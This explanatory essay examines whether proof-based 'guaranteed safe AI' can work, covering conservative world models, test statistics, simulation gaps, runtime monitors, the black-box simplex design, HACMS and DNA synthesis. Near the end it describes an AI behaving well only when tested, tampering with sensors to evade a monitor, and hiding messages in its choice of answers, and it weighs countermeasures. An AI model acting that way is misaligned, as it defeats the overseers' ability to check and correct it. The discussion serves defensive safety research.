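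So a bound can be informative for a real and difficult problem, and Hatfield-Dodds's claim is too strong as a general statement. But the proof doesn't show that the bounds are sound. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, although an older system had given both crews instructions. One crew followed the air traffic controller, who told them to descend while the system was telling them to climb. A model in which pilots always obey within 5 seconds excludes that accident. A model that let pilots ignore the system would include it, but then nobody could prove that the system prevents collisions.

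Control engineers often fit their bounds to measurements. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems*, count a robot's model as conservative if every measured output lies within the range the model predicts. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, took a simple model of a robot touching objects and added just enough nondeterminism to cover everything they had recorded. A model fitted this way covers the recorded behaviour but may not cover everything the robot can do.

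Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) show in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a deliberately pessimistic model can cover new tests but fail when the controller changes. They tested a car brake on a bench, simulating stops from 100 kilometres an hour with the brake hot, cold, wet or corroded. They fitted a single model to six of the tests, and its predicted ranges also covered two tests that were not used for fitting. Then they doubled the strength with which the controller corrected the brake pressure. In the next test, the pressure built up faster and left the predicted range between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the start. To cover this test, they had to widen one of the model's bounds by about a third and make another 2.7 times as large.

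The researchers also give a formula for how likely such a model is to cover a new test of the same kind. On average, the chance is at least

1 − (number of bounds fitted) / (number of tests + 1).

With six bounds and six tests, the formula gives 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. Getting to 99% would take 599 tests. The researchers say their eight tests are too few for a useful guarantee. The formula doesn't cover the test with the altered controller, because that was a different kind of test.

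With more data, the results are much better. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff fitted a model to 200 half-second recordings of a large industrial robot arm, and it covered about 98% of new ones. That is impressive for a real machine, but a minute contains 120 half-seconds. If the misses were independent, the chance of a minute without one would be only about 9%. A miss means only that the robot did something the model doesn't allow, not that there was an accident, but a proof based on the model doesn't apply while the miss lasts.

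These cases support about half of what Hatfield-Dodds says. Engineers can find bounds narrow enough to prove useful things about aircraft, brakes and robots. They have much more trouble showing that the bounds are sound, and their evidence for soundness is usually statistical or depends on people following a procedure.

His objection is strongest for the systems that worry AI safety researchers most. Another commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could produce a sound bound on human psychology. Someone suggested that people are safe from manipulation by any message shorter than N bits, but added that nobody knows a good value for N. The bound is certainly sound if N is so small that the AI can't send anything, but that would make the AI useless.

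### What a wide range doesn't cover

Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that reality is complicated and "also partially unknown". Wide ranges handle the complication well, but how well they handle the unknown parts depends on how those parts behave.

Conservative models can cover causes that nobody has thought of, if those causes act through a quantity that the model already bounds. The limit of 5 on the tank's heat gain covers sunshine, wet insulation and a warm lorry parked outside, as long as they add up to no more than 5. This is an advantage over a model that calculates the gain from a list of causes, because that list might omit the lorry.

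But suppose the tank has a second inlet through which a worker sometimes adds hot liquid, immediately raising the temperature by 15 degrees. A model without the inlet gives the same results as one in which the inlet is always shut. Leaving out a variable therefore amounts to fixing it at a single value, the narrowest possible range, without anyone having decided to. Widening the heat gain from 5 to 6 wouldn't cover the 15-degree jump. The early proofs about ACAS X similarly fixed the other aircraft's acceleration at zero, but the researchers knew about that assumption and could later replace it with a range.

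A wrong range is easier to deal with than a missing variable, because the range is written down and an auditor can question it. If two experts disagree about a range, they can use the wider of their two, and the proof will hold if either of them is right, but this doesn't help with a variable that isn't in the model.

The problem is worse for an AI that acts on the internet than for a tank. One comment on Dickson's post imagines a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database server and triggers a bug that nobody knows about. One could prove a great deal about the program itself, but to prove that it does no harm elsewhere, the model would have to include every other system it might affect, along with their undiscovered bugs. The only obvious conservative choice is to assume that any request could do anything, which would forbid all of them.

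### When a bound is easier to support than a model

People who use a deliberately pessimistic model still have to show that the real system never exceeds the model's bounds, but they don't have to show that the model is exact.

The new question is harder in one respect, because a few weeks of data give a good estimate of the average gain but little information about the largest gain the tank will ever have. The bound is therefore easier to support mainly when something besides the data limits the quantity, such as the temperature of the steam or the size of a valve. It also helps if a generous margin has few drawbacks. Doubling the thickness of a steel beam may cost very little, while doubling the assumed response time of an aircraft's pilot could make most of the proofs about the aircraft fail.

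It also matters whether anything is likely to push the system towards its bounds. An AI searching for the most productive plan might find that opening the steam valve further speeds up the process. If the model allows a gain of at most 5 at any valve setting, the verifier will approve the plan. But if the figure of 5 came from a log of days when workers kept the valve at its usual setting, the plan could push the gain to 7. The gain would still stay within the bound if the valve couldn't open any further.

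## How much can staged testing and monitoring establish?

Engineers don't have to settle every question about a tank before they switch it on. They can first try a system where mistakes do little harm, extend its use as evidence builds up, and keep comparing the model with what happens. This is the proponents' third main reply to the objection that nobody can prove a world model adequate. The first two are to use many models and to use pessimistic ones.

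### Five stages

Suppose a company wants an AI to run the batteries on a power grid. It might go through these stages:

| Stage | What could refute the model or the controller | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with past data | Recorded voltages differ from the predictions | Whether the grid will behave the same way under an AI |
| Simulation | The controller breaks the specification in a simulated heatwave | Whether the simulator resembles the grid |
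| Hardware tests | A real relay opens more slowly than the model allows | Whether relays that have spent 20 years outdoors behave like those on the bench |
| Limited deployment | One district does something the model rules out | Whether other districts are similar, and how much the watching staff helped |
| Wider deployment | Many controllers together cause swings that one could not | Whether next year will be like this year |

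Hardware tests usually combine real and simulated parts. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes software-in-the-loop tests, where the driving software runs in a simulated world, from hardware-in-the-loop tests, where physical components such as the car's control unit receive simulated inputs. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car drives through a partly or wholly virtual environment.

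One clear failure at any stage shows that something is wrong. A pass supports the next stage only if the two stages are alike in the ways that matter, and it is easy to underestimate how much wider deployment changes. One AI-run district is too small to affect the whole grid, but a hundred districts with identical controllers might all start charging their batteries at the same moment.

### What a clean record is worth

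The tank model's 3,000 error-free steps, which supported an error rate of at most one in 1,000, are an instance of a general rule. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. So n trials without a failure support a rate below about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

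| Target failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per thousand hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| One per million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| One per billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The last row is a real requirement from aviation, where rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire life of all aeroplanes of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put that life at 100 million to a billion flights, which implies a limit of about one failure per billion hours.

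Two papers in 1993 showed that testing falls far short of establishing the reliability that life-critical software needs. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed to fail in only one out of a billion ten-hour missions. They calculated that, on average, a single copy would run for 1.1 million years before it failed, and that even 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce the first failure.

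They also examined a popular shortcut, in which testers fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Even if the trend in data from six programs had continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a system that has not yet failed will keep working. If an observer knows only that the system has run for t hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another s hours without one is t/(t + s). It therefore has an even chance of lasting another t hours, but only a one in 11 chance of lasting another 10t hours.

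Faster testing helps in some cases. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, if a system makes one decision a day and testers can run each decision in a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 months. But at that speed, a simulator has to supply the world's response to each decision. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main limit was now how far people could trust the test equipment and the program that judges the results.

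The rule also shows why deployment should grow slowly. Suppose a company runs its controller at ten sites for a year without a failure, then installs it at 1,000. The pilot's n hours of operation support a failure rate below 3/n per hour, and the 1,000 sites will run for 100n hours in the next year, so a clean pilot is compatible with up to 300 failures that year. If the company only doubled the number of sites, the figure would be six.

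All this assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. Engineers often test dangerous situations on purpose because this is a good way to find faults, but the 3/n bound doesn't apply to such tests. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that testers can calculate an overall failure rate from these tests only if they know how often each situation comes up on the road.

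### How other evidence lowers the burden

Passengers fly in aeroplanes that have not had 340,000 years of testing, because engineers have other reasons to trust them. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how to combine those reasons with testing. Suppose engineers have reviewed a system thoroughly and are 95% confident it has no dangerous faults. If it then runs for n hours without failing, it will probably run for another 10n hours without failing.

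This is because a failure now requires two unlikely things: the system must have a fault, which has a 5% chance, and the fault must have stayed hidden through the test but cause a failure soon afterwards. A fault that often causes failures would probably have done so in the test, and a very rare one probably won't cause a failure soon. Even in the worst case, which lies between these two, the chance of a failure in the next 10n hours is under 4%, compared with 10 in 11 without the prior confidence.

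Bloomfield and Rushby combine this with gradual deployment, which they call bootstrapping. In its first year, a new aircraft system might run for only 100,000 hours across all its copies, so 10,000 hours of testing is enough. The first year's record then supports more hours of operation in the second year, and so on.

This depends on what justifies the 95% confidence. For conventional software, it comes from people who understand the design. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that AI components can earn the same confidence, because nobody understands in detail how they work. A proof about the controller doesn't require that understanding, but it assumes the world model is correct, so the engineers would need to be 95% confident in the model. If an AI wrote the model and reviewers miss half of the wrong entries, that confidence is hard to justify.

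A proof can also show what to test. Suppose it establishes that the tank can overheat only if the cooler and an emergency steam valve fail on the same day. To support a rate of one in a million directly, the factory would need three million clean days. If the two parts fail independently, each needs only a failure rate below one in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 clean days per part to support. More generally, Dalrymple and colleagues note that two independent parts with failure rates of 1/n have a combined rate of 1/n². But as with the grid's relays, the parts may not be independent. Littlewood and Strigini report that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail together, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

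### Whether simulated tests predict real ones

Real trials are so slow that most testing has to be done in simulation. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked how well this works with a full-size self-driving car. In their scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and continues. They wrote it in a formal language, with ranges for when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The safety specification required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian.

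A program ran 1,294 test cases in a simulated copy of a Californian test track, and 2% of them broke the specification. The researchers picked seven cases and ran them 23 times on the real track with a dummy on a moving platform.

- Two cases were unsafe in simulation. On the track, five of their eight runs were unsafe, and in one of these the car hit the dummy.
- Five cases were safe in simulation. On the track, 14 of their 15 runs were safe.

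The simulation was useful for finding danger. Someone picking cases at random would have needed about 50 to find one that was unsafe even in simulation, and a day on the track took eight people and allowed only about 25 runs. The results are much weaker as evidence of safety. In the one bad run of a "safe" case, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, while the simulation had predicted 5.85 metres. Even if the 15 runs had been a random sample, one failure among them would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

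More recent work shows that simulation can overestimate or underestimate how often a driving system fails. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles. They tested two driving systems, one with separate modules for sensing and planning and one with a single neural network that turns camera images into steering. The table shows how many runs failed.

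| Test | Fully real | Fully simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added to real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modules, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |

With simulation alone, the team would have trusted a system that fails in the first and last rows. In the middle row, they would have looked for a fault that the real car doesn't have. The modular system stopped failing on the real track when the researchers gave it the true positions of the obstacles, so the trouble was in what its sensors detected. The samples are small and the car is a toy, but the pattern suggests that testers should include the real sensors as early as they can.

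Simulators are better at comparing systems than at measuring one. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, built a simulated copy of a low-cost robot arm that ranked five control systems in the same order as tests on the real arm. But it overestimated every system's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points. A company could rely on such a simulator to choose between two controllers, but a regulator could not use it to decide whether the chosen one fails too often. Good rankings also don't always hold in new settings. Hickok cites a retest of SIMPLER, an earlier robot simulator, whose rankings agreed only weakly with new results from real robots.

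A few real trials can correct for a simulator's bias. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated trials. The team repeats 50 of those trials on the real robot and finds that the simulator's success rate for those 50 is 20 points too high. The corrected estimate is 70%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) shows that this correction can give tighter bounds than the real trials alone if the simulator predicts which trials will succeed. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that adding simulated trials didn't make the estimate more precise when simulated and real outcomes were only weakly related.

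The correction works for failures common enough to appear in the real trials. Zhao and colleagues propose approving a simulator once its failure rate is close to the rate in a sample of real driving, then checking again after deployment. They warn that a small sample will usually contain no examples of a very rare failure. A simulator that leaves out the cause of that failure will produce none either, so the two rates will match exactly. The board-game programs with a missing rule passed their tests in the same way.

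### Watching for the model to fail

Once a system is running, a runtime monitor can test the model continuously. One example is the tank with a heat gain of 0 to 5 degrees a step, a cooler that removes 6, and a limit of 50.

1. **Predict.** The tank is at 42 and the cooler is off. According to the model, the next reading will be between 42 and 47.
2. **Compare.** The thermometer reads 49, so the gain was 7 and the model is wrong.
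3. **Switch.** The monitor takes control away from the AI and gives it to a simple fallback, which shuts the steam valve and runs the cooler.

A monitor can catch an omission that nobody thought of. If a worker adds hot liquid through the inlet that the model leaves out, the temperature jumps and the monitor raises the alarm, even though it has no information about inlets.

A programmer could get the monitor's thresholds wrong, so ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives the monitor from the verified model. For the tank, the monitor would check that the change in temperature, after adding back 6 if the cooler ran, is between 0 and 5. ModelPlex also produces a proof that the model allows any observed step whose measurements pass this check. It can derive a similar check for the controller's commands, so if an opaque AI proposes a command that fails the check, the monitor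 can reject it before it takes effect.

This closes the gap between the model and the monitor. It also lets a program check part of the adequacy claim one step at a time, though no program could settle that part in advance. But the check covers only steps that have already happened and quantities that somebody measures. If the thermometer has slipped out of the liquid, it might keep reading a steady 42 while the tank boils.

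An alarm can also come too late. If the gain is 7 when the tank is at 44, the next reading is 51, and the tank is already over its limit when the monitor detects a problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden behind another object, plans a path through the obstacle, and then has too little time to stop. Some harms can't be undone even if the monitor detects them immediately, such as when an AI has sent out a dangerous recipe.

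Engineers can have more time to respond if they set the alarm to go off early, for example when the gain passes 4, but this causes more false alarms. If a grid controller acts once a second and one step in 10,000 sets off a false alarm, the fallback will take over about nine times a day. The operators will then be tempted to loosen the threshold or switch the monitor off.

The fallback needs a model of its own. If the real gain were 7 and the fallback only ran the cooler, leaving the steam valve open, the tank's temperature would keep rising. The fallback would then fail in the situation that set off the alarm, because its designers had relied on the same wrong figure for the gain. Shutting the valve is better because it works for any gain that comes from the steam, but someone has to know that the valve still closes.

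### Keeping a way back

The black-box simplex design deals with late alarms by checking each action before it happens. It has an advanced controller, which can be any AI, and a simple baseline controller as a fallback. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that the verifier only has to show that the baseline controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next action, not prove that the advanced controller will always be safe.

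Suppose the tank's cooler takes one step to start. A tank at 47 with the cooler off is still within its limit of 50, but even if the cooler is switched on now, the tank could reach 52 before it starts working. So before each step, the verifier works out what would happen if the AI left the cooler off for one more step and the fallback then took over.

| Temperature now | After the AI's step, at most | While the cooler starts, at most | Decision |
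|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 44 | 49 | Let the AI continue |
| 42 | 47 | 52 | Switch to the fallback now |

Engineers need to prove only once that the tank loses at least 1 degree a step when the cooler is running. The verifier therefore checks just two steps ahead, however complicated the AI is and however long it has been running. If the fallback takes over at 42 degrees, the tank reaches at most 47 before it starts to cool.

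This makes the proof much easier and reduces what people have to know about the world. The model has to be right about what can happen in the next two steps and how the fallback works, but it doesn't have to predict where the AI's plans will lead next month. The short proof still depends on the bound on the gain, because if the gain can reach 7, a tank at 39 could go to 46 and then 53.

The design also needs a state to fall back to. A factory can stop and a car can usually pull over, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, so its baseline controller has to be able to land it. For an AI that advises millions of people, it isn't clear what the baseline controller would be or how it would undo the effects of advice people had already followed.

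### Guarantees that expire

Dickson objects that people will get guarantees over short periods at best. Proponents answer that short guarantees can be useful if people renew them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed time, after which it shuts down or goes into a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again.

A grid controller might get a safety certificate that lasts 24 hours. Each day, engineers would update the model with the latest measurements, and the verifier would try to prove the controller safe for the next day. The bounds could be much tighter than for a whole year, because tomorrow's forecast might be 18 to 24 degrees while the year's range is −10 to 40. Shorter periods make each proof easier but leave less time to complete the next one.

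The daily risks still add up. If each certificate guarantees a 99.9% chance of a safe day, the guaranteed chance of a safe year is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. A controller could also do something today that causes harm only after the certificate has expired, such as wearing out a transformer. To prevent this, the specification can require the grid to end the day in a condition from which the fallback could recover. This protects against wear only if someone thought to include it in the model.

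### Whether a monitor concedes the point

Hatfield-Dodds has said that monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. This is true if a real guarantee means certainty about the world, because monitoring could then never detect a failure. It's a fair criticism of anyone who says that a proof about a model makes further checking unnecessary.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* presents monitoring as an extra layer of defence in case the model differs from reality. The proof shows that the system is safe as long as the model holds, and the monitor checks whether it still does. The monitor needs the model's predictions to compare with its readings. Without monitoring, people might keep relying on a proof for months after it stopped applying.

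Suppose the model fails on one day in 1,000, and the monitor and fallback miss one failure in 100. If these failures are independent, an uncaught failure happens on one day in 100,000. But they often aren't independent. A team that never thought about hot liquid might leave it out of the model and also put the only thermometer at the far end of the tank from the inlet.

Bloomfield and Rushby also favour defence in depth, with simple, well-understood guards around AI components that nobody fully understands. A nuclear reactor's guard can measure temperature and pressure directly, but a self-driving car's guard has to locate other cars, which itself takes AI. They suggest guarding that AI with simpler systems in turn, but the simplest might only be able to detect that something is close and brake.

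### When the system or an attacker chooses the conditions

The 3/n rule assumes that failures occur at random, so its figure is almost meaningless when an attacker is looking for them. Suppose an AI misbehaves only when a message contains a certain string of eight letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so three million random tests would almost certainly miss it, but someone who knows the string needs only one attempt. OpenAI and outside testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but Dalrymple and colleagues recall that users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

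The AI can also cause trouble without an attacker, because a search for the best plan tends to favour plans whose results the model overestimates, as Wang and colleagues note. The pilot's clean record is weak evidence that such a plan is safe if the AI was weaker then or had fewer options.

An AI working against its overseers could behave well through all five stages if it can tell a test from real use, and more testing of the same sort would only make people more confident. Against such an AI, checking every action is much better protection than a clean test record, because the black-box simplex verifier applies the same test to the AI's commands whatever its motives. To cause harm, the AI would have to find an action that is harmful in reality but harmless in the model, and then keep the monitor from detecting the difference, perhaps by interfering with a sensor. That is hard if its only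 output is a command to turn a cooler on or off, and much easier if it can write software, send messages or hire people.

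## For which systems is a guarantee relative to a model useful?

Whether a guarantee relative to a model is useful depends on how much the model has to describe and how well people can test it. The table starts with the systems that are easiest to model.

| System | What the model has to describe | How people can test the model |
|---|---|---|
| Software | What each processor instruction and each request to the operating system does | Run huge numbers of instructions on real chips and compare |
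| Grids, aircraft and vehicles | Physical forces, wear, weather and the people who operate the system | Bench tests, trial runs and monitoring, which rarely include the worst failures |
| Biology | How molecules, cells and bodies affect each other | Laboratory experiments, which are slow and sometimes too dangerous to do on people |
| Human behaviour | What people will believe and do after reading something | Surveys and experiments, which may not carry over to new messages |

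### Software

The gap is smallest for software because engineers design processors to follow a written description. A model of the processor can copy that description and be reused for every program that runs on that type of chip. The model can still be wrong, as timing attacks showed for seL4's hardware model.

HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested how well proofs about software hold up against attackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how professional hackers first had six weeks of full access to the documents and source code of several vehicles, and found serious weaknesses in every one. They commanded a small quadcopter in flight to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control of the quadcopter.

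The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines of it, and proved three things about the whole system:

- It has no memory errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, which attackers often exploit.
- It discards every message that is malformed or doesn't come from an authorised sender.
- If a proper message reaches the quadcopter, the motor controller eventually acts on it.

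The last of these doesn't guarantee that messages will arrive, since an attacker can jam the radio. The hackers got another six weeks with the new design and all its code, but this time they failed to break in.

For the next, harder test, the researchers added an unverified camera program running on Linux and used seL4 to separate it from the flight software. They gave the hackers administrator access to the Linux side. The hackers destroyed the camera program during a flight, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. They also failed to break out of the Linux side of a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

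Attackers can realistically get into a drone through its camera. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes hackers who entered a quadcopter with conventional software this way, replaced its encryption keys and flew it back to their own base. In August 2021, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the HACMS quadcopter. Gernot (2021) reported on the seL4 mailing list that they failed.

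This is good evidence about the assumptions as well as the proofs, because skilled people spent weeks looking for exploitable differences between the model and the machine. But the programme assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded attacks by anyone with physical access to the vehicle, so the results provide little evidence about either.

Fisher and colleagues also describe a case in which the model was wrong. The compiler CompCert, which translates source code into machine code, comes with a proof that the translation preserves the code's meaning. In 2011 John Regehr reported that random testing had found 325 bugs in various C compilers, including CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in a part the proof didn't cover and in the model of the hardware. Testing found no mistakes in the part the proof covered, even after six years of processor time. Programmers can find errors in a model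 of a chip by running code on the chip.

### The proofs about 123 libraries

For a long time the main obstacle was labour. Fisher and colleagues report that proving seL4's 10,000 lines of C correct took 11 person-years, plus nine more to develop the methods and tools. AI has since changed this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

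The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a library many partly random inputs to see whether any makes it crash. A proof can cover every input, including the about 10²⁴ possible files of just ten bytes, which would take 38 million years to test at a billion files a second.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the terms of the guarantee. For 239 test programs, no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, in a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. That leaves out a lot:

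- A function that none of the 239 test programs uses could still crash.
- A library can meet the specification and give wrong answers. An image library that turned every photograph upside down would pass.
- RISC-V is an open processor design that few servers use. A company that compiles the same library for another kind of chip gets different machine code, which these proofs don't cover.

Other researchers are already working on the last of these. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published eight days after Anthropic's announcement, presents a proof about the behaviour of an entire Linux program on x86, the processor design used in most servers and many personal computers. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V, but the same model can be reused for many programs. A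 proof about the finished machine code also removes the need to trust the compiler.

The guarantee for the 123 libraries is narrow but worth having, because attackers use memory errors to break into computers and a company can check whether its own system meets most of the conditions. For example, the company knows what chip it uses, and it can reject files over 64 megabytes.

### From correct code to a safe landing

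The HACMS helicopter also had a geofence, software that overrides everything else to keep the craft inside a set area. The researchers proved this software correct. In a demonstration, neither a maintenance worker who loaded malicious software nor a camera that came with malicious software could make the helicopter leave its area. But staying inside the area also depends on the wind, the engine and the accuracy of the helicopter's position readings, which a proof about the code doesn't cover.

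Dickson illustrates this difference with Mars missions. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover in 2021. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. If those figures are right, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

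That is a large improvement for a mission nobody can repair after a crash. But Dickson is right that it doesn't prove the rover will land safely. Such a proof would need a model that covers the wind, air density, the parachute's strength and the rocks on the ground. Engineers can test a parachute on Earth, but they can't rehearse the whole landing because Earth has stronger gravity and much thicker air. At most, they could prove that the rover lands safely under certain conditions, for example if the wind stays below a certain speed and nothing breaks.

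A guarantee relative to a model is more useful when people can keep checking the conditions it depends on. A grid operator, for example, measures voltages all the time and can replace a transformer that behaves oddly. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann writes that the approach suits areas that scientists understand well and where chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate. Her examples are electrical grids, supply chains and the management of research and development. People affect all of these, but she thinks this is manageable where individual differences average out.

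Suppose a million households on an electricity grid each use 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt. If they act independently, total demand averages a million kilowatts with a standard deviation of only 1,000, or 0.1%. The operator can predict the total very accurately without knowing what any one household will do, because the individual variations mostly average out. But if a heatwave, or an AI sending every household the same price offer, leads a tenth of them to switch on a 2-kilowatt air conditioner at once, demand jumps by 20%. The model therefore has to include whatever might make households act together, including the AI's own decisions.

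For grids, such guarantees are still a goal. Collision avoidance is further along, with proofs about ACAS X, though these depend on pilots following instructions. In supply chains, ARIA's programme page describes a team led by the start-up HASH that interviewed more than 80 people working in the supply of medicines. The team built mathematical models of the process and is now working with companies to build and test AI systems. Work like this provides the sort of knowledge a world model needs, but a guarantee for a working supply chain is still some way off.

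### The dispute over DNA synthesis

A DNA synthesiser takes a sequence of letters from a computer and makes the corresponding molecule. Someone could use one to make a dangerous virus, perhaps with an AI's help. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed hardware with provable limits, such as a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues later suggested a more ambitious proof, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative bound.

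Dickson objected that predicting how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds took Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking for a proof that each sequence is safe for humans. He said this would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He added that biologists don't know the function of about 40% of human RNA, and that the proof would also need quantum chemistry far beyond what anyone can do.

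Omohundro replied in a comment on Ammann's post that they had never proposed this. They assumed a list of allowed sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up. The machine then only has to follow a rule like this:

```
if sequence in approved:
    synthesise(sequence)
```

A proof would have to show that nothing else in the machine's software can start the synthesis, and that nobody can get around that software by tampering with the hardware. Omohundro acknowledged that ruling out physical attacks requires a model of the device and of what the attacker can do.

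The list therefore answers Hatfield-Dodds's objection by taking the biology out of the proof. The board still has to know which sequences are safe, and scientists have to wait for approval to make anything new. The board also has to consider what people could build from the approved sequences, because in principle someone could assemble any genome from the million or so possible sequences of ten letters. The list would give no protection if the board approved all of those because each is harmless alone.

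Ammann defended a version that keeps some of the biology. She argued that showing a virus can't get into a human cell is enough to show that it can't infect a human. One would pair each protein in the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. Each calculation covers a patch of cell surface with a radius of 100 nanometres. If a virus had 20 proteins and human cells had 5,000 kinds of surface protein, there would be 100,000 pairs to check, which is a lot of work but far less than simulating a body.

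This conservative model would also block some useful things, such as gene therapies that need to enter cells. But if it included only the proteins, it would still miss how influenza viruses get in, because these viruses attach to a sugar on the cell's surface. The calculations would also need a reliable upper limit on how strongly two proteins might interact. A program that is usually right isn't enough, because wrongly ruling out one interaction could let a dangerous virus through.

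| Rule for the synthesiser | What a proof would establish | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Never make a listed pathogen | The machine can't make anything on the list | New pathogens, and altered ones the list doesn't include |
| Make only approved sequences | The machine can't make anything the board hasn't approved | The board's mistakes, and harmful things people assemble from approved pieces |
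| Never make a virus that could enter a human cell | In the model, none of the virus's proteins lets it in | Toxins, viruses that attack crops, and ways into the cell that the model omits |
| Never make anything harmful to people | In a model of the human body, the sequence does no harm | Whatever biologists don't yet know about the body |

The critics are right about the last rule, and nobody in the dispute has shown how to meet it. The first two are more feasible, because the proof only has to cover comparing strings of letters and controlling a machine. But they protect people only from synthesisers that have the safeguard, not from the existing machines that Omohundro complained let anybody make anything.

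Ammann's rule falls in between. She describes it as one part of a "civilisational immune system". Scientists would find every sequence that might help something enter a cell and look for an antibody against each. Synthesisers would not make any sequence for which no antibody could work. A network would monitor the environment for the rest, and clinics would make the antibodies when needed. Ammann says this is too hard for now and offers it partly as an illustration. The plan also changes the intended guarantee from "this sequence is harmless" to "we could treat anyone it harmed", which depends on clinics as well as molecules.

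### Chatbots and limits on what an AI can send

Dickson's other example was a chatbot with a proof that it never misinforms anyone. Its designers couldn't know whether a reply would end up in a private email or a political speech, or whose mind they would have to model. They would also have trouble defining misinformation, since a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people.

Ammann, one of the leading proponents of these guarantees, agrees with him. She doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots, the most widely used kind of AI, because language is so open-ended that writing a formal safety specification for it seems intractable.

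She suggests limiting how much an AI can communicate if it might manipulate people. Suppose a factory asks an AI for a production schedule, and 1,024 schedules meet all the requirements. The AI can hide a message in its choice, because picking one of 1,024 options conveys 10 bits. After 20 such requests, it could have sent 200 bits, enough for 25 characters.

To prevent this, the factory can ask for the cheapest schedule, with ties broken alphabetically, and require a proof that the AI's answer is the only one that fits. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it can send at most one bit per request. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, the verifier can instead limit how many acceptable answers the AI can choose from.

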